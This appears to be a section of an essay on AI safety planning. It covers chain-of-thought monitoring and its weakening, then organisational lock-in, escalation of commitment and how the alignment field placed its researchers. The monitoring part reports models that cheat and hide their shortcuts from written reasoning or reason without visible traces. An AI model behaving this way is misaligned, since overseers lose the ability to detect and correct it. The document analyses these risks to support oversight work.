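The Plan C roadmap anticipated some of this. By one of Greenblatt's estimates, if AI multiplies the labour going into AI research by some factor, it multiplies safety research by that factor to the power of 0.6. A 15-fold speedup in AI research would then speed up safety research only about 5 times, partly because safety results are harder to check. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040*, a co-author agreed that making AI systems competent enough at philosophy might be very difficult, and wished the team had thought about it more carefully.

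### A safeguard that nobody planned

Developers have had a similar experience with reading what models write before answering, but here they came to depend on the safeguard before they found out how fragile it was.

In early 2022, Google researchers trying to improve language models' answers, rather than their safety, reported that models solve more problems if they write out the intermediate steps. That August, the researcher Tamera Lanham proposed overseeing models by reading these steps. OpenAI published its first alignment plan the same month, but left this idea out of both the plan and the Superalignment announcement. Caution was reasonable at the time, since studies in 2023 found that a model's written explanation often omitted something that had influenced its answer.

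The method became important because developers began training models to reason at length in writing. OpenAI released its first such model in September 2024, and other developers soon followed. These models often needed the written reasoning to solve hard problems, so it was more informative than an explanation composed afterwards. In March 2025, OpenAI reported that a monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating than one with access only to its actions.

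Planners then adopted the practice. Marius Hobbhahn's plan of January 2025 already put keeping models' reasoning readable among its first priorities, as Longterm Wiki notes. In July 2025, "Chain of Thought Monitorability", by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, called monitoring this reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity". It asked developers to measure how well people could monitor each new model's reasoning, publish the results, and take them into account when deciding how to train and release models. In Mintzberg and Waters's terms, an emergent strategy was becoming a deliberate one.

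In December 2025, Rohin Shah told 80,000 Hours that his median guess was that the safeguard would stay useful for about four years, or until late 2029. The evidence since then has mostly been bad. In September 2026, Jakub Pachocki warned that OpenAI's main check on its alignment methods was weakening. In October, Google disclosed in "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" that a training penalty had accidentally affected a model's written reasoning. The model then discussed its shortcuts less openly, but did not necessarily take fewer of them. Developers had known since 2025 that this kind of training could spoil the safeguard.

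In November, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in "What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?" that models' ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. The same month, METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the company's progress on that measure had been about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years. If both findings hold, Shah's four years look optimistic. In December, the UK AI Security Institute concluded in "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have more control over what their reasoning shows. It added that other methods cannot yet fully replace monitoring visible reasoning.

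A monitor that catches some bad behaviour is still worth running, and a confession in a model's reasoning is still evidence of it. But a clean record is now weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was in 2025.

Developers gained a lot by departing from their early plans. They got a safeguard that needed few resources, years before anyone had a reliable way to read a model's internal activity, and it showed them kinds of cheating they might otherwise have missed. A research head who had insisted in 2023 on funding only the methods in the Superalignment announcement could have lost these gains. Pich and colleagues would call this learning, because the teams noticed something their plans had not allowed for and built on it.

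They were slower to prepare for losing readable reasoning as a safeguard. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" in effect proposed a signpost, but it set no threshold and did not say what should replace the safeguard if a model fell below one. A developer could have specified both in July 2025. By Dewar's test, the long research needed for a replacement was a reason to begin at once. Shah's team and OpenAI were at least thinking about what might come next. But the Plan C roadmap names readable reasoning as the most promising fallback if its other methods fail, so its fallback was weakening too.

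A successor that developers started in 2025 might still not have been ready by December 2026. In that case, a prepared plan could have listed the tasks developers would take away from models as the models' reasoning became harder to read. The limited permissions that Shah recommends for AI agents would be a good starting point, because they restrict what a model can do whether or not anyone can follow its reasoning. For instance, a developer could have decided that an agent whose reasoning people can no longer monitor may suggest changes to the code that trains the next model but may not make them.

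## How plans and practices become hard to leave

Developers still read models' written reasoning as a safeguard, partly because they have no full replacement for it. But an organisation can also stay with a method after a better one appears because switching has become too difficult. This is called lock-in, and it has several causes.

One reason plans become hard to leave is the money already spent on them. In 1981 Senator Jim Sasser argued that stopping work so late on an unfinished canal, the Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, would waste the funds already invested. Economists consider this reasoning a mistake, because the money is gone whether or not anyone finishes the canal.

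The other causes are real disadvantages to switching. Researchers who have spent three years building monitors would need new tools and time to become equally good at something else. A company may look unreliable if it drops a method it publicly promised to use. And if a law requires a certain kind of document, a company must keep producing it even after finding a better way to manage the same risk.

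In an invented example, a team tests models with tools it built itself. A new method would save it 10 person-weeks of work a year. The team looks three years ahead, so it counts a saving of 30 person-weeks. Switching at the start would take 12 person-weeks. Each year of delay adds 8 person-weeks to the work of switching, because the team trains more people to use the old tools and collects more old results that it would have to reproduce.

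| Years with the old tools | Cost of switching | Saving over the next three years | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 person-weeks | 30 person-weeks | Switch |
| 1 | 20 | 30 | Switch |
| 2 | 28 | 30 | Switch, just |
| 3 | 36 | 30 | Stay |

By the third year, the team refuses to switch to a method that is as good as it ever was. The team has calculated correctly and ignored the money already spent. If it looked five years ahead, it would expect to save 50 person-weeks and would still switch. AI developers have good reason to look less far ahead because their methods go out of date quickly, but this makes switching harder to justify. A public promise would also make the team refuse sooner. If explaining why it was dropping the old tools took 6 more person-weeks, the team would refuse after two years instead of three.

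The table includes only labour. If the new method also caught dangerous models that the old one missed, it would be well worth 36 person-weeks of work, but a manager who looked only at the workload would still reject it.

### Putting more money into a failure

People may also stay with a failing choice because they made it. The psychologist Barry Staw tested this in 1976 with 240 students at the University of Illinois, who played the financial officer of a struggling company. Some chose which of two divisions would get $10 million, while others read that a previous officer had chosen. All of them then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division did either better or worse than the other, and divided another $20 million between the two.

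Students gave the most to the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had failed. Staw thought they were trying to justify their first decision. Researchers call this behaviour escalation of commitment.

The result has been hard to reproduce. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, repeated the experiment with 400 people online. The table gives the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants gave to the division chosen first.

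| Result of the first choice | Participant made the first choice | Someone else made it |
|---|---|---|
| The chosen division did better | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| The chosen division did worse | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People favoured their own choices, as Staw had found, but they did so whether or not the choice had failed. They also gave less money to a failing division than to a successful one, and even those who had picked the failing division gave most of the money to the other. In this experiment, being responsible for a bad decision made people slower to abandon it but did not stop them from doing so.

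Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, found no effect of responsibility among 365 Polish speakers, who simply put more money into the more promising division. But they left out Staw's step of asking students who made the first choice to write a brief justification of it. The results may differ because of that omission, the translation or the different participants. It would be worth finding out whether the justification matters, because anyone who publishes a research plan has to write one. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an index of attempts to repeat Staw's study, also lists a 2022 paper with mixed results.

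In 2012, Sleesman and colleagues published a meta-analysis of the causes of escalation. According to *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, they reviewed over 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more after spending more money and time. They also found more escalation among people who were responsible for the original decision or confident in their abilities, and less among people who knew what else the money could buy. A research head could apply this last finding by asking for the best alternative use of the money whenever a team requests another year of funding.

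Managers also tend to overrate employees they hired. Someone who chose an alignment method may likewise be the wrong person to judge whether it works.

A reputation for persistence can be worth having. In Dorison, Umphres and Lerner's *Staying the course*, people who escalated their commitment were later more trustworthy, returning 15 per cent more money than those who had backed out. Participants were equally likely to escalate in public and in private, possibly because they had already internalized how others would judge them. If the same is true of research teams, keeping a plan private will not make it much easier to abandon.

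### Locked in without a plan

An organisation can become locked into a practice that nobody planned or promised. In 1988, Barbara Levitt and James March described one way this happens, which they called a competency trap. An organisation gets good results from an inferior method, so it keeps practising that method and never becomes skilled enough at a better one to see its advantage.

The hypothetical alignment team, which gave up on models' internal activity and turned to monitoring their written reasoning, could fall into this trap. Suppose its monitors catch 70 per cent of cheating after a year of practice. A method based on internal activity would catch 90 per cent after a year, but only 30 per cent after a month. Every January the team tries the other method for a month, gets 30 per cent, and sensibly goes back to its monitors. It is comparing a method it has practised with one it hasn't,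 and the difference in results grows as the monitors improve.

March generalised the point in 1991. He distinguished exploitation (refining what an organisation already knows how to do) from exploration (looking for something new). Exploitation usually brings benefits sooner and more reliably, so an organisation that learns from its results will tend to do more of it, even if this ruins the organisation in the long run.

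In March's computer model, an organisation keeps an official set of beliefs and updates it by learning from members whose beliefs are more accurate than the official ones. The members also adopt the official beliefs over time. If they do this quickly, everyone soon agrees and learning stops while some of the beliefs are still wrong. Slow learners help because they keep their unusual beliefs long enough for the organisation to discover which are right. Some staff turnover can help for a similar reason.

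A published plan could do harm in the same way if new researchers quickly adopted its assumptions. But a team without a written plan can also have an orthodoxy, and newcomers may find it harder to challenge because nobody has written it down. Routine doesn't always protect the old method, though. At monthly meetings, Intel moved factory capacity out of memory chips while its leaders still saw it as a memory company.

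### When staying is right

Pankaj Ghemawat, a business scholar, argued in his book *Commitment* (1991) that firms get lasting advantages by making commitments that are hard to reverse. A firm that keeps every option open cannot build anything that takes years and is useful for only one purpose. Honda's Super Cub factory was such a commitment, and would have been an expensive mistake if nobody had wanted small motorcycles.

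Ghemawat also pointed out that leaving can be as hard to reverse as staying. He called this lock-out. A developer that disbands a research team can't count on getting it back two years later, when the members have other jobs and their tools no longer work with current models.

Research is especially easy to abandon too early. The University of Pennsylvania demoted the biochemist Katalin Karikó in 1995, when her work on messenger RNA was failing to attract grants. She carried on, and in 2023 she shared a Nobel Prize for discoveries that made the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 possible. Her example may overstate the value of persistence, because people who persisted for decades with an idea that didn't work don't win prizes for it.

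Suppose a developer funds ten projects that each need four years to produce a usable method, and three will succeed. Managers who cancel every project without a usable method after a year will cancel all ten, while those who never cancel anything will pay for seven failures in full. To do better, managers need earlier signs that a project is going to work, and researchers should name these signs before they start.

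### Where the alignment field put its people

AI safety researchers disagree about whether their field made a bad commitment. In the online discussion of Anthropic's 2026 policy, Oliver Habryka described a choice the field had faced about three years earlier. He and others wanted to persuade governments that AI progress was already too fast, and to limit the computing power that companies could use to train a model. Other people wanted to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and get companies to promise safeguards that depended on the results. Habryka had the rough impression that around 60 per cent of the field's talent and funding moved into plans of the second kind, but he gave no count.

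Another participant thought he was overstating it, because many people had kept working on ways to understand and reduce misalignment, for example at Redwood Research. This participant also said that METR and Apollo Research, two of the main testing organisations, had moved substantially away from this strategy at least a year earlier.

Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, objected that METR had not used up much experienced technical talent. She thought only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time on technical AI safety before joining. A critic replied with a list of 14 staff, saying they had long been part of the AI safety community and would probably have worked on a related project if they had not joined METR. Barnes went through the list and answered that many of them had been doing something else, such as policy work, grantmaking or a degree.

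Barnes counted people METR had taken from technical safety jobs, while the critic counted people who might have done other useful work. The critic's count better reflects how much other work was lost, because a graduate who learns to test models could have learned to do something else. But it depends on guessing what 14 people would have done and covers only one organisation, so we can't use it to judge whether 60 per cent is right.

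METR's skills have also turned out to be useful for more than conditional commitments, and an investment is much easier to leave when people can use what they learned for something else. Barnes describes METR's strategy as continually working out how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, so that AI does not take the world by surprise. METR could still do this after Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. For example, it later assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models.

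Holden Karnofsky drew a different lesson from the same history. He accepted that political support for slowing AI had fallen well short of what he had hoped for, and that some of the original hopes for conditional commitments now looked untenable. But he thought this counted even more heavily against campaigning for an immediate pause. Habryka answered that he had never expected much support, and that support in early 2026 was close to what he had predicted in 2023, or perhaps slightly higher. They agree that support was weak but disagree about which strategy this discredits, and nobody can test what would have happened if the money had been spent differently.

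*Have we already lost* (2026), a retrospective by someone who helped write the first blog post on responsible scaling policies, describes the plan as its author understood it in mid-2024. Conditional commitments would buy time. Developers would then use AI systems to produce useful research, with alignment methods that only had to work on models able to double or triple research productivity. Finally, people would turn this research into technical and political solutions. The author thinks this last step got the least effort because many people hoped they could "wing it".

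The plan favoured placing people at Anthropic and in capability testing, and the author says the community largely did so. One commenter objected that this was the plan of a group around Constellation, an AI safety research centre in Berkeley, not of the whole field. If so, the charge of lock-in is weaker, because a field in which several groups follow different plans can drop one of them more easily.

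The second part of *Have we already lost* concludes that voluntary commitments by single companies probably won't hold, and that the more ambitious technical research has largely not paid off. The author estimates that Anthropic now has most of the field's talent, weighted by skill. In 2024 it had the largest share but not a majority. The author even says that the community no longer really exists independently of Anthropic. One commenter called this an exaggeration, since there are plenty of other AI safety organisations. Another pointed out that small models don't show most of the interesting or worrying behaviour, so technical work is much harder without access to the most capable ones.

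The concentration of researchers at Anthropic looks more like lock-in than the investment in testing does. A researcher who leaves may lose access to the models the work depends on, and those who stay may come to share the company's view of which problems matter. The author grants that concentration could be the right choice if the field's best hope is for Anthropic to get far enough ahead that it can use safer methods. But if Anthropic is wrong about an important question, much of the field could make the same mistake at once.

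### One company's format

GovAI notes that many companies modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, and that lawmakers then drew on these frameworks. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued in 1983 that organisations facing uncertainty tend to imitate others that seem successful, and that laws and professional training make them even more alike.

The spread was partly deliberate. Karnofsky says one of the original goals was to try out practices that could later go into regulation. He hoped lawmakers would treat the voluntary practices as a minimum if political support was strong, but if it was weak, those practices might be the best anyone could get.

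The law now makes it harder for a company to drop its safety framework than to change the framework's contents. Anthropic has rewritten its policy several times, but a large developer in California can't choose to go without a framework. Even if researchers found that a regulator could manage the same risks better by testing models itself, companies would still have to write frameworks until lawmakers changed the rules. By then, the companies would have staff whose jobs were to write them.

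GovAI does not expect current frameworks to remain suitable as AI becomes more capable, and warns the industry against settling too early on one approach. But advocates of regulation wanted some lock-in. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. A law that requires a framework at least prevents companies from abandoning the practice entirely when it becomes inconvenient. Lawmakers could get some of this protection with less rigidity by setting a deadline for reviewing the format.

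### How MIRI changed course

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in 2022 challenged AI companies to publish their plans, has publicly changed its strategy twice. In December 2020 it announced that it had made limited progress on the research directions it had started in 2017, which had most excited its leaders. It said the leaders would spend much of their time looking for something better.

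MIRI took about three years to settle on a new strategy. In January 2024 it said it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It wanted governments to agree to stop the development of more capable AI. Later that year it parted ways with the team working on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems for which MIRI had long been known.

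Several of the usual causes of lock-in were weak at MIRI. It had no product or customers, and no law referred to its methods. Its donors mostly supported its general aim of preventing an AI catastrophe, and in 2021 large gifts of cryptocurrency helped fund its search for a new direction. Its leaders had said for years that alignment was extremely hard, so they could admit that one approach had failed without contradicting themselves.

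Secrecy probably also made it easier for MIRI to abandon its research plan. Since 2018 MIRI had kept most of its new research private by default, so few outsiders had built on it or had reason to defend it. But outside researchers also could not point out mistakes early, and they learned little from the failure. An AI developer that kept its research private in the same way would find its plan easier to abandon but harder to correct.

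MIRI may find its present strategy harder to leave. Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and the institute now campaigns publicly for its view. If new evidence suggested that alignment was much easier than they think, they would have to retract much more than researchers with an unpublished programme would.
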